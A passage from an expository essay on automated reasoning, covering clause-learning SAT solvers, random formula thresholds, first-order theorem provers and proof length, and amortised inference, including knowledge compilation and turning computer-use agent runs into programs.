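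The solver failed twice. Ordinary backtracking, making the same guesses in the same order, fails four times before it gives up a = true, because it tries both values of d for each value of b. If thirty separate pairs like b and c were guessed before d, backtracking would fail about two billion times, while clause learning would still fail only twice.

Clause learning is useful for industrial formulas, which often describe a circuit or a program with many parts that barely interact. A clause learned about one part remains valid whatever values are assigned in the others. Many variables also follow from a few choices, as a circuit's outputs follow from its inputs, so a formula with a million variables may need far fewer than a million guesses.

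Solvers still spend much of their time working out forced values. Chaff, which Matthew Moskewicz and colleagues published in 2001, made this much faster by watching only two items in each clause and revisiting the clause only when one of them became false. It also favored variables from recent conflicts when guessing, which kept the search in the part of the formula where it was failing. Current solvers often restart but keep their learned clauses, and they delete clauses that no longer seem useful to save memory. Marra, Genevès and colleagues write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that SAT solvers can handle problems with millions of variables.

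The learned clauses all come from resolution, so Haken's bound also applies to a basic clause-learning solver. Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that, with ideal guesses and enough restarts, such a solver can match the shortest resolution proof to within a polynomial factor. Backtracking without learning cannot do this, since on some formulas its smallest search tree is exponentially larger than the shortest resolution proof. But Atserias and Müller's theorem implies that no efficient rule can always supply the ideal guesses unless P = NP.

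### Random formulas

To study typical difficulty, researchers often generate random 3-SAT formulas. Each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each with an even chance of being negated. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that the difficulty for a backtracking program depended strongly on the ratio of clauses to variables. A formula with few clauses had many satisfying assignments, so the program soon found one, while a formula with many clauses produced contradictions after a few guesses. Formulas were hardest near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half were satisfiable. Later calculations using methods from statistical physics put the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.27 for very large formulas.

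A simple calculation gives an upper limit for this threshold. A random clause rules out one in eight assignments, so a formula with n variables and rn clauses has on average

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn)

satisfying assignments. This average falls below 1 when r exceeds about 5.19, and large formulas beyond that point are almost always unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a minority of formulas with very many solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 4.27 clauses per variable the average is above 200,000, although many of the formulas have no solution at all.

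Random formulas above the threshold become easier as the ratio rises, but Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above it, almost all large random formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. In practice, an unsatisfiable random formula with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that handles industrial formulas thousands of times larger. Satisfiable random formulas are more tractable. A method called survey propagation can find solutions for formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

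### Why industrial formulas are easier

One proposed explanation is that industrial formulas have small *backdoors*, sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once they have values. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Selman reported in 2003 that a formula from a logistics planning problem, with 6,783 variables, had a backdoor of only 12 variables, which have 4,096 combinations of values. The explanation is incomplete because a solver does not know in advance which variables form the backdoor, and finding them can take a long search.

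Another explanation is that circuits and programs are built from separate parts, and the formulas that describe them keep this structure. Carlos Ansótegui and colleagues represented industrial formulas as networks, linking variables that share a clause, and found that most divide clearly into communities. Clause learning should benefit from this, as it does in the small example above. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas with strong community structure can still need exponentially long resolution proofs. Community structure may well help on real formulas, but it cannot fully explain why they are easy.

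The formulas in everyday use are also partly selected for being easy to solve, because engineers often rewrite, split up or abandon those that a solver cannot handle. None of these explanations reliably predicts how long a solver will take on a new formula.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

Clause learning can also help with problems that lack the convenient structure of industrial ones. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 may not all be red, since 9 + 16 = 25. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for the answer.

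Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each Pythagorean triple then needs two clauses, one to rule out all red and one to rule out all blue. A solver found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. For the numbers up to 7,825, the task was to prove that none exists. After simplification, the formula for this case had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses, so it had more than 10¹¹²⁷ possible assignments.

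Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a method called *cube-and-conquer*. They first split the problem into a million parts, then divided these further, using a solver that tests the consequences of several possible guesses before choosing one. A clause-learning solver then solved the pieces. The researchers also halved the search by fixing the colour of one number, since swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another valid one.

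The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or roughly 38,000 core-hours. The full proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can reconstruct the proof.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) classify this proof as brute-force search, meaning a refined form of generating possibilities and testing them. The label is fair in that the proof works through an enormous number of cases and offers little explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. But the proof was feasible almost entirely because of the refinements, since no computer could have tried even a tiny fraction of the colourings one by one.

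### Algorithms and hardware

Solvers have improved greatly since the 1990s, and faster computers are only part of the reason. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on twenty-year-old hardware. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. *The SAT Museum* (2023), by Armin Biere and colleagues, ran solvers from three decades on the same modern machines and found steady progress.

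Thorsten Koch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that solvers in the related field of mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, had become about 1,000 times faster in twenty years. They attributed a factor of about 50 to better algorithms and 20 to faster hardware.

When solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, faster hardware adds only a few variables to the largest formula a solver can finish. A better algorithm can reduce the exponent itself, at least on formulas with the right structure.

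Solvers have continued to improve in the annual SAT competitions, where they typically get 5,000 seconds for each of about 400 formulas. Biere and colleagues' solver Kissat, or programs derived from it, won the main track in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, first rewrites the formula with additional variables, a limited use of the technique that allows short proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

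In 2025 Cunxi Yu and colleagues used AI agents based on language models to rewrite solvers from the 2024 competition, and reported that the new versions beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. These improvements are hard to express as a growth rate because the organisers change the formulas and tend to leave out those that are far too easy or too hard for current solvers.

### Does symbolic reasoning scale?

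Some symbolic reasoning methods do not scale on some families of formulas. Resolution, for example, needs exponentially many steps to prove the pigeonhole principle, and neither faster hardware nor better guesses can change that. If P ≠ NP, every method that always answers correctly, including any neural network that does so, takes more than polynomial time on some SAT formulas, so this limit is not a reason to replace a solver with a neural network.

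Symbolic methods can solve some very large problems. Marra and colleagues accept that some of the underlying problems are NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP), but they warn against a "blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale". Solvers routinely handle formulas far too large for exhaustive search, and sometimes fail on formulas with a few hundred variables, so size alone is a poor guide to how much computation a formula needs.

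Solvers' running times are still hard to predict. An engineer usually cannot tell from a new formula whether a solver will need a second or a year, and a small change in how the formula describes the problem can make the difference. Users therefore set time limits and often run several solvers, or several configurations of one solver, in parallel.

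## Why proofs in richer logics can be out of reach of search

A SAT solver with enough time and memory always finishes, because a formula has only finitely many assignments. First-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", has no such limit. Take two statements:

1. Person(Ada)
2. not Person(x), or Person(mother(x))

If Ada is a person and the mother of any person is a person, resolution can prove in three steps that Ada's maternal grandmother, mother(mother(Ada)), is a person.

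Now suppose the question is whether Ben is a person. No proof exists, since neither statement has anything to do with Ben. A program that works forward from the statements derives that Ada's mother is a person, then her grandmother, then her great-grandmother, and never stops. A program that uses the set of support strategy starts from the negated conclusion, "Not Person(Ben)". This combines with neither statement, so the program stops immediately.

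### What Church and Turing proved

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can always determine, in finite time, whether a first-order statement follows from given axioms.

Turing's proof, which Beeson outlines, relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can solve it in general. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that reads any program's text, checks whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction. Turing then wrote first-order axioms that describe a machine's run step by step, so that "this machine stops on this input" follows from them exactly when it is true. A program that could decide what follows from axioms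 would therefore solve the halting problem.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every statement that follows from first-order axioms has a proof from them. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will therefore eventually find a proof of any such statement. If the statement doesn't follow from the axioms, the program may run forever, and in general its user cannot tell whether to keep waiting.

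It follows that no computable function of a statement's length, however fast it grows, gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement. Suppose some function, such as 2^(2ⁿ), did give such a limit for statements of length n. A program could calculate the limit, check every text up to that length, and report that the statement has no proof if it found none. The program would then decide provability, which is impossible. In the logic of SAT, by contrast, an unsatisfiable formula with n variables always has a resolution proof of at most about 2ⁿ steps.

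### How a saturation prover works

Most leading first-order provers, including Vampire and E, use a method called *saturation*. In *The Vampire Diary*, Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025) describe how Vampire separates the clauses it has already processed from those still waiting. At the start, the axioms and the negated conclusion are all waiting. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a waiting clause.
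2. Combine it with every processed clause that it matches.
3. Simplify the results and delete any that other clauses already cover.
4. Add the remaining results to the waiting clauses.

*Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020) lists three ways a run can end. The program may derive a contradiction, which completes the proof. It may run out of clauses to combine, which shows that the conclusion does not follow. Or it may reach its time or memory limit, which leaves the question open. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes Vampire as very good at proving theorems but able to disprove only some non-theorems.

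The waiting clauses soon greatly outnumber the processed ones. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) describes the growth as roughly quadratic. If every clause combined once with every earlier one, processing 1,000 clauses would produce about 500,000 new ones, and processing 10,000 would produce about 50 million. According to Dean and Naibo, EQP generated 49,548 equations before finding its short proof of the Robbins conjecture.

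Deleting redundant clauses helps considerably. In the 21-line derivation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, six lines state that the object a is R, although line 11 already established that everything is R. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) explains that a new general clause can also make older ones redundant. The program can therefore sometimes delete more clauses than it adds.

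The most important decision is usually which waiting clause to process next. Provers mostly combine a preference for short clauses with a preference for old ones. They favour short clauses because the contradiction they are looking for is the empty clause, which has length zero, and they process some of the oldest so that none waits forever. One successful strategy takes ten short clauses for every old one. *ProofWatch* (2018) reports that most of the clauses provers choose still contribute nothing to the proof. *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026), by E's developers, reports that favouring clauses related to the conclusion has only a limited effect overall.

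A perfect clause-selection rule would choose only clauses that end up in the proof. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) argues that such a rule must be intractable to compute, because it would essentially eliminate the search. The theorem prover Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, so even a moderately slow rule, including one learned from earlier proofs, can take more time than it saves.

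### Choosing facts from a library

The search becomes much harder to control when a prover can use a large library of proved facts. *Proof assistants*, which are programs in which people write proofs for a computer to check, have libraries containing many thousands of these facts. Tools called *hammers* pass some of them to an automatic prover to fill gaps in a proof.

Suppose a library has 10,000 facts, a proof needs five of them, and each fact combines with 1% of the others. Combining the facts with one another once produces about 500,000 clauses, none of them derived from the conclusion. Working backwards from the conclusion avoids producing these clauses, but if each new clause combines with 100 facts, there are still a million possible sequences of three steps.

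*Premise selection* is the problem of choosing which facts to give the prover before the search begins. The prover cannot succeed, however long it runs, if the selection leaves out a fact that every proof needs, and it may run out of memory before it reaches a proof if the selection includes too many facts. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five facts from 10,000, so a program cannot try them all and has to estimate which facts are relevant. It can do this, for example, by looking at the symbols they share with the conclusion or by using a model trained on earlier proofs.

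### Lemmas shorten proofs

A lemma is an intermediate result that a proof establishes once and can then reuse. Suppose a proof needs the same fifty-step argument for twenty objects. Repeating the argument for each object takes 1,000 steps, while proving a lemma that covers all of them and applying it in one step to each takes 70.

Lemmas that build on other lemmas save far more steps. Suppose that whenever a number has some property d, the next number has it too. A program that applies this rule one number at a time needs about a billion steps to show that if 1 has d, so does 1 + 2³⁰. But applying the rule twice proves the lemma that if any x has d, so does x + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves the same for x + 4, and the thirtieth such lemma reaches x + 2³⁰.

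A lemma can also give a program an easier target. Steve Winker had already proved that finding two elements x and y with x + y = x was enough to settle the Robbins conjecture, so EQP settled it by searching for those instead of deriving all the laws of Boolean algebra.

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any first-order proof with cuts into one without them, a procedure called *cut elimination*. Cut-free proofs are convenient for search because they use only parts of the axioms and the conclusion, with particular objects filled in. A program that allowed arbitrary cuts would have to consider every possible statement as a lemma.

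But cut elimination can make a proof enormously longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of statements whose proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while their shortest cut-free proofs grow like a tower of powers. Such a tower starts with 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and the next number, 2^65,536, has 19,729 digits. This growth is *non-elementary*, meaning it eventually overtakes 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) and every other tower with a fixed number of levels.

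### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave an even more extreme example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses a function f on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with three equations:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

Two more statements concern a property d. The number 1 has it, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has property d. The first values of f are:

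| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| x = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| x = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |
| x = 5 | 2 | 4 | a tower of 65,536 twos | far larger |

The direct proof shows that 2 has the property, then 3, then 4, and so on up to f(5, 5), which is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. Boolos proved that any cut-free first-order proof needs a comparable number of steps. Resolution can do somewhat better because it can combine a rule with itself to get a rule that covers two steps, then four, but this removes at most one exponential. Even unrestricted first-order lemmas would remove at most a tower of powers, and f(5, 5) is a tower whose number of levels is too large to write out.

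Boolos's short proof instead uses two definitions. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, also contains the next one. N is the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set. The proof then has four steps:

1. The numbers with property d form an inductive set, so every number in N has property d.
2. In the first row of the table, f(1, y) is in N whenever y is in N, because the row starts with 2 and each entry is 2 more than the last.
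3. If this holds for one row, it holds for the next. The next row also starts with 2. To find each later entry, take the previous entry and look up that column in the row above. If the previous entry is in N, so is the new one.
4. Using step 3 four times extends the result to the fifth row. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too, and by step 1 it has property d.

The definition of N refers to every inductive set. In first-order logic, "every" applies only to objects, while in *higher-order logic* it also applies to sets and properties of objects.

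Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested several higher-order provers on this problem. None could solve it from Boolos's five statements alone. When the researchers added definitions of "inductive" and of what it means for f(x, y) to be in N, the prover E found a 45-inference proof in 13.8 seconds, generating the intermediate lemmas itself. Merging the two definitions into one reduced the time to 0.3 seconds.

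The provers could not invent the definitions because their search methods were designed to avoid cuts. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) reports that this was still generally true in October 2026.

A prover that has a definition still needs a way to determine when to use it. Beeson gives the example of the commutator, which in algebra abbreviates x⁻¹y⁻¹xy. Some proofs require replacing the abbreviation with the full expression, while others require recognising a long expression as a commutator. The provers Beeson surveyed in 2003 either always expanded such a definition or never did.

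### Expressiveness and tractability

In the 1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a trade-off between how much a language can express and how hard it is to reason in it. A simple database only lists facts, so answering a question may take little more than a lookup. A language with "or" lets an engineer record that a fault is in the pump or the valve without knowing which. A program may then have to check both possibilities, and twenty such statements can produce about a million combinations.

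A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. In 1984 Brachman and Levesque studied a language for describing categories such as "people whose children are all doctors". A program could check in polynomial time whether one category included another. Adding a way to narrow a relation, for example from "children" to "children who live abroad", made this check at least as hard as deciding whether a SAT formula is unsatisfiable.

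*Horn clauses* are a common compromise. They have at most one item without "not", so they can express facts and rules of the form "if p and q, then r". Suppose a program is given the facts that it is raining and cold, and the rules that rain makes the road wet and that a wet road in the cold becomes icy. It derives that the road is wet, then that it is icy, and stops. It never has to guess, and each rule adds its conclusion at most once, so with careful bookkeeping the work grows only in proportion to the total length of the rules.

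But "the fault is in the pump or the valve" is not a Horn clause. Horn clauses also no longer guarantee a quick answer in full first-order logic. The rule about mothers, for example, is a Horn clause, and it led to an endless series of conclusions.

Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that restricted languages often cannot express information their users need. Users then have to record and reason about that information separately, so the restriction moves some of the work outside the language.

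Boolos's example suggests a stronger objection. All five of his statements are Horn clauses, so a restricted language can express the problem, but the short proof needs a much richer language. Benzmüller and colleagues contrast this with the usual lesson of complexity theory, that more expressive languages make reasoning harder.

The trade-off applies to methods that must handle every question in a language, so it is consistent with Boolos's result, which is about the length of one proof. A richer logic usually increases the branching factor b of a search but can reduce its depth d. Halving the depth does not shrink the search if the branching factor rises from b to b², since (b²)^(d/2) = bᵈ. In Boolos's problem, the depth falls from a number too large to write out to a few dozen, which would justify almost any increase in branching.

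### Is finding proofs inherently difficult?

Dean and Naibo use results like these in what they call the "basic argument" that finding proofs is inherently difficult for computers. It updates an argument by Lighthill that the computer scientist Michael Rabin made more precise in 1974. It has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty is accurately measured by the complexity of deciding which statements have proofs.
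2. For a wide range of relevant axioms and logics, that problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has such high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult on any computer that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The second premise has strong support. No program can decide what follows from the usual axioms of set theory, or from any sound axioms that include basic arithmetic. Arithmetic without multiplication, called Presburger arithmetic, does have a decision procedure. Davis programmed it in 1954 and used it to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. But Michael Fischer and Rabin proved that every such procedure needs more than

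2^(2^(cn))

steps for some sentences of every sufficiently large length n, where c is a constant above zero. If c were 0.1, a sentence of 100 symbols could need about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

The third premise is also reasonable for arbitrary instances. Dean and Naibo consider whether neural networks could be an exception because they perform many operations in parallel. They point out that any actual chip can perform only a fixed number at once, so parallel hardware cannot keep up when the number of operations required grows without limit.

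The first premise is much weaker, because the complexity results cover every statement in a language, including ones nobody would ask about, while mathematicians study a small and unusual selection. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously and compare it to primality testing, which is easier for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 because a special test exists for them. The questions mathematicians ask could likewise be easier than most.

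A program could in principle decide whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by checking every text up to that length, so undecidability is not the main obstacle to finding a proof that people could read. But there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ such texts in an alphabet of fifty symbols. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked John von Neumann how the time a machine needs to answer such questions grows with the permitted length. If P ≠ NP, no program can find every short proof in polynomial time, but a program might still find many of the ones that mathematicians want.

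Dean and Naibo defended their conclusion by examining three successes of automated methods, including the Robbins and Pythagorean triples proofs. They argued that in each case a program had used brute force to find an object it could check. The Riemann hypothesis is different because it is equivalent to a claim about every whole number, which checking numbers one by one can never confirm. But this difference does not put the hypothesis beyond automated methods because, as Dean and Naibo acknowledge, a formal proof is also a finite object that a program can search for and check.

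In 2024 they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer could reasonably be credited with resolving, and wrote that such a case would be "highly germane" to their argument. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is one. It does not affect the theorems behind the second and third premises, but it is strong evidence against using the hardest statements in a language to predict how difficult mathematicians' own questions will be for AI.

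Nobody has a good general theory of which questions are easier. Dean and Naibo suggest studying "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that people are likely to ask about, but they knew of no systematic attempt to study this. The questions mathematicians ask may be easier because they choose ones that existing concepts and lemmas can help to answer. If so, a program could learn from past proofs some of the patterns that make these questions easier, even if nobody can state them explicitly.

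## Amortisation: paying in training for cheaper answers later

A program that learns from past problems does a large amount of computation once, in training or preprocessing, so that each later query needs less. Computer scientists call this *amortisation*, after the accounting practice of spreading a large cost over many years. Whether amortisation saves computation overall depends on how many queries follow and how closely they resemble the ones the program prepared for.

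### Reusing earlier work

Gershman and Goodman (2014) point out in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* that most general-purpose methods for reasoning with probabilities are memoryless. These methods treat every query separately, so answering the same query twice takes twice the computation. *Amortised inference* reuses earlier results to answer related queries.

The simplest way to do this is to store partial results. Gershman and Goodman tested whether people do so by asking them about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if their superior defected and a 30% chance otherwise. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. When people answered the easier question first, their answers to the harder one correlated weakly (0.28) with the value calculated from their earlier answer using probability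 theory. This correlation disappeared when the easier question came later. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question relatively faster after answering the easier one.

Stored results take up memory and only help when the same step comes up again. A more ambitious approach is to learn a function that also covers new queries. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) described this aim in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* as doing computation upfront so that a program can answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

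### Replacing a search with a function

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a general definition of amortisation. Many tasks require a program to take an input x and find the answer y that minimises a function f(y; x). For a walking robot, x could be the position and speed of every joint, y the force to apply at each one, and f a measure of how badly the movement would turn out. An ordinary solver starts a new search for every x. *Amortised optimisation* instead trains a function ŷ(x) to predict the best answer, y*(x), directly.

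There are two main training objectives. Both adjust the function's parameters to make an average over the training inputs as small as possible:

- Regression minimises the average of ‖y*(x) − ŷ(x)‖², the squared distance between the best answer and the predicted one.
- Objective-based training minimises the average of f(ŷ(x); x), the cost of the predicted answer.

Regression needs a supply of solved examples, which can take a lot of computation to produce. It also works badly when an input has several equally good answers. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a model trained on examples of both may average them and steer the robot into the obstacle. Objective-based training needs no solved examples, but the program must be able to calculate how the objective changes with the answer, and training can settle on a poor answer that no small change improves.

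Suppose the cost is f(y; x) = (y − x²)². The best answer is x², but suppose a program could find it only by searching. If the model is a straight line and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both objectives produce the same line, ŷ(x) = x − 1/6. This line replaces the search with a single subtraction but introduces a small error. For x = 0.5, it predicts about 0.33, while the best answer is 0.25.

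Amos measured the saving on a simulated humanoid robot, whose state consists of 45 numbers and whose joints need 17 forces. The robot's *policy*, a learned function that chooses its next action, chose forces for 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than a standard optimiser that started from scratch. In another test, a network that summarises images was about 25,000 times faster than the same optimiser.

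These ratios leave out the computation used for training, and a specialised solver might have narrowed them. The robot's cost function was itself a neural network's estimate. Amos warns that a more thorough search can exploit errors in such an estimate and find movements that score well but fail on the real system, so a slower search does not always give a better answer.

### The break-even point

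Let C be the cost of training, s the cost of one search and m the cost of one call to the trained model. Answering n queries by search costs ns, and answering them with the model costs C + nm. The two totals are equal when

n = C / (s − m)

If training takes 1,000,000 seconds, a search takes 100 seconds and a model call takes 0.1 seconds, the break-even point is 1,000,000 / 99.9, or about 10,010 queries.

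| Queries | Total for search (seconds) | Total for training and model (seconds) | Model's average per query, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,100 | 1,000.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 100.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |

Making the model ten times faster brings the break-even point forward by only nine queries, because the model already took negligible time per query. Making the solver ten times faster pushes the break-even point back to about 101,000 queries. An estimate of the benefit of training can therefore go out of date when someone improves the solver.

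C should also include the computation used to solve the training examples. In this case, solving 10,000 examples with the same solver would use up the million seconds. If training needs N examples that each take one search to solve, the break-even point is always more than N queries. Training on solved examples therefore saves computation only when future queries outnumber the examples, unless the examples already exist.

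The formula also holds only if the task stays the same and both methods give equally good answers. If the task changes and the model needs retraining, its owner has to spend much of C again. C and m are not always fixed either, since a developer can often train for longer to get good enough answers from a smaller model that uses less computation per answer.

### Compiling a theory

Symbolic systems can amortise too. In *knowledge compilation*, a program translates a formula once into a form that makes later questions easy. Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, compiled formulas into Horn clauses, which a program can reason with in time proportional to their length. Consider a machine with a fault in its pump or its valve, either of which sets off an alarm:

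1. not pump, or alarm
2. not valve, or alarm
3. pump or valve

Clause 3 is not a Horn clause, and no set of Horn clauses has exactly the same meaning as these three. Kautz and Selman's method therefore produces two approximations. The upper bound contains everything that follows from the formula and can be written as Horn clauses, which here is just "alarm". The lower bound is a Horn statement that implies the whole formula and is no stronger than necessary. There are two candidates, "pump and alarm" and "valve and alarm", and the program needs only one. Suppose it keeps "valve and alarm" and then receives three questions:

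- **Does it follow that the alarm is on?** The upper bound implies this, so the answer is yes.
- **Does it follow that the pump is faulty?** Anything that follows from the formula also follows from the lower bound. "Valve and alarm" does not imply a faulty pump, so the answer is no.
- **Does it follow that the pump or the valve is faulty?** The lower bound implies this but the upper bound does not, so the approximations cannot settle it. The program has to use an ordinary solver on the original clauses, which gives the answer yes.

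Because the program can always return to the original formula, it remains sound and complete.

Kautz and Selman tested an even simpler version, whose bounds were plain lists of facts, on random 3-SAT formulas near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables. For formulas with 200 variables, compilation took about 3,900 seconds. A thousand questions then took 55 seconds, compared with 12,962 seconds for a solver alone. By the break-even formula, compilation saved time overall after about 300 questions. The bounds settled roughly 83% of the questions but removed more than 99% of the solving time, so they must have settled most of the hard ones. For 75 variables, compilation took about six minutes and the solver alone needed only 258 seconds for a thousand questions, so compilation broke even after about 1,700. Compilation took longer for the larger formulas but broke even after fewer questions,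 because each search it replaced was so much longer.

The compiled form can also be far larger than the original. Kautz and Selman give the example of a rule that anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist. Three more clauses concern reading habits, such as one stating that anyone who reads John McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist. Each of the three conditions in the first rule can therefore be replaced by the matching reading habit, so the upper bound needs 2³ = 8 clauses, and with thirty conditions it would need more than a billion.

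Adding a new concept avoids this growth. A "computer science buff" can be defined as anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, with similar definitions for the other two fields. One clause about the three kinds of buff then replaces all eight. The definitions add only a few clauses per field, and they work much like the abbreviations that shorten proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

Other compiled forms keep the formula's exact meaning. The pump example is equivalent to

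(pump and alarm) or (not pump and valve and alarm)

This form has two useful properties, defined in *Compiling Possibilistic Networks* (2012). It is *decomposable*, because the items joined by each "and" share no variables, and *deterministic*, because the two alternatives cannot both be true. A program can therefore count satisfying assignments without searching. The first alternative allows two assignments, because the valve can take either value, and the second allows one, so the total is three.

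*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares many such forms by their size, and by which questions a program can answer from them and which changes it can make to them in polynomial time. A form that supports more operations may take more space, so an engineer who only needs to know whether statements follow from a formula may choose a different form from an engineer who needs to count the formula's satisfying assignments.

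### Turning an agent's actions into a program

Recent work has used the same idea to reduce the computation needed to run language models. A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a desktop by looking at the screen and choosing each click or keystroke. It normally replans the whole task on every run, even if it has filed the same kind of expense report a thousand times.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn one recorded run into a program. Ordinary code handles the parts that stay the same, such as the order of the steps, and small calls to neural models handle the parts that vary, such as finding a button on the screen. Their system then runs the program, uses other models to judge where it went wrong, and uses a coding model to revise it.

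In one task, the agent had to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue. The first version of the program tried to select all the slides with a keyboard shortcut, but the shortcut had no effect and only the first slide changed. The revised version edited the presentation file directly and succeeded in all three test runs.

The cheapest agent in the study, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on tasks in scientific software, cost $0.081 per run. A program cost $2.03 to build and $0.0054 per run, so it repaid its construction after

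2.03 / (0.081 − 0.0054) ≈ 26.8 runs

This was the slowest of four combinations of model and benchmark to break even, and the fastest took 3.1 runs. Measured in time instead of money, breaking even took 8.6 to 16.9 runs. As with Kautz and Selman's formulas, the initial work was recovered sooner on harder tasks. The agent's cost per run was four to six times as high on a benchmark of general desktop tasks as on the scientific tasks, but the cost of building a program was only 14% to 52% higher.

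The programs were also more consistent. They succeeded in all three attempts on 26.0% of the scientific tasks, compared with 13.6% for the GPT-5.6 Terra agent. Both still failed on most tasks, so the break-even figures compare the cost of attempts, successful or not. The figures also exclude the cost of training the language models.

A program helps less when the task changes. Suh and colleagues built programs on variations of a task and tested them on the original. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 55% of tasks when the variations had changed details such as dates or file names, and on 60% when they had changed the computer's starting state. On workflows that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks and the agent on 22.4%. The recorded runs averaged 158 steps and the programs averaged 970 lines, and information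 was lost in converting the runs into programs.

### Learning to reason

Knowledge compilation starts with a formula that somebody has already written down. In *Learning to Reason*, Khardon and Roth (1994) asked whether a program could do better by learning about the world directly, with the questions it will have to answer in mind. They found a class of formulas where a program can efficiently learn to answer questions, even though no efficient method exists for reasoning from the formula itself. For another class, a program can learn to answer questions even though nobody knows how to learn the formulas efficiently in the usual sense.

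For example, suppose a maintenance program has 2,000 records of a machine's past states, each listing every fault and alarm. Someone asks whether the pump or the valve is always faulty when the alarm is on. The program checks every record and answers yes if it finds no exception. This takes 2,000 quick checks, however complicated the rules that govern the machine.

If the statement is always true, the program is certain to answer correctly. If the statement is false in at least 1% of states, the chance that 2,000 independent records contain no exception is

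0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

If each statement is either always true or false at least 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake across a million different questions is at most about 0.2%.

This is consistent with the evidence that SAT is hard. A statement follows from a formula unless some assignment satisfies the formula and makes the statement false. A solver has to search for such an assignment, while the maintenance program gets satisfying assignments from the machine's past states, which all satisfy the machine's rules.

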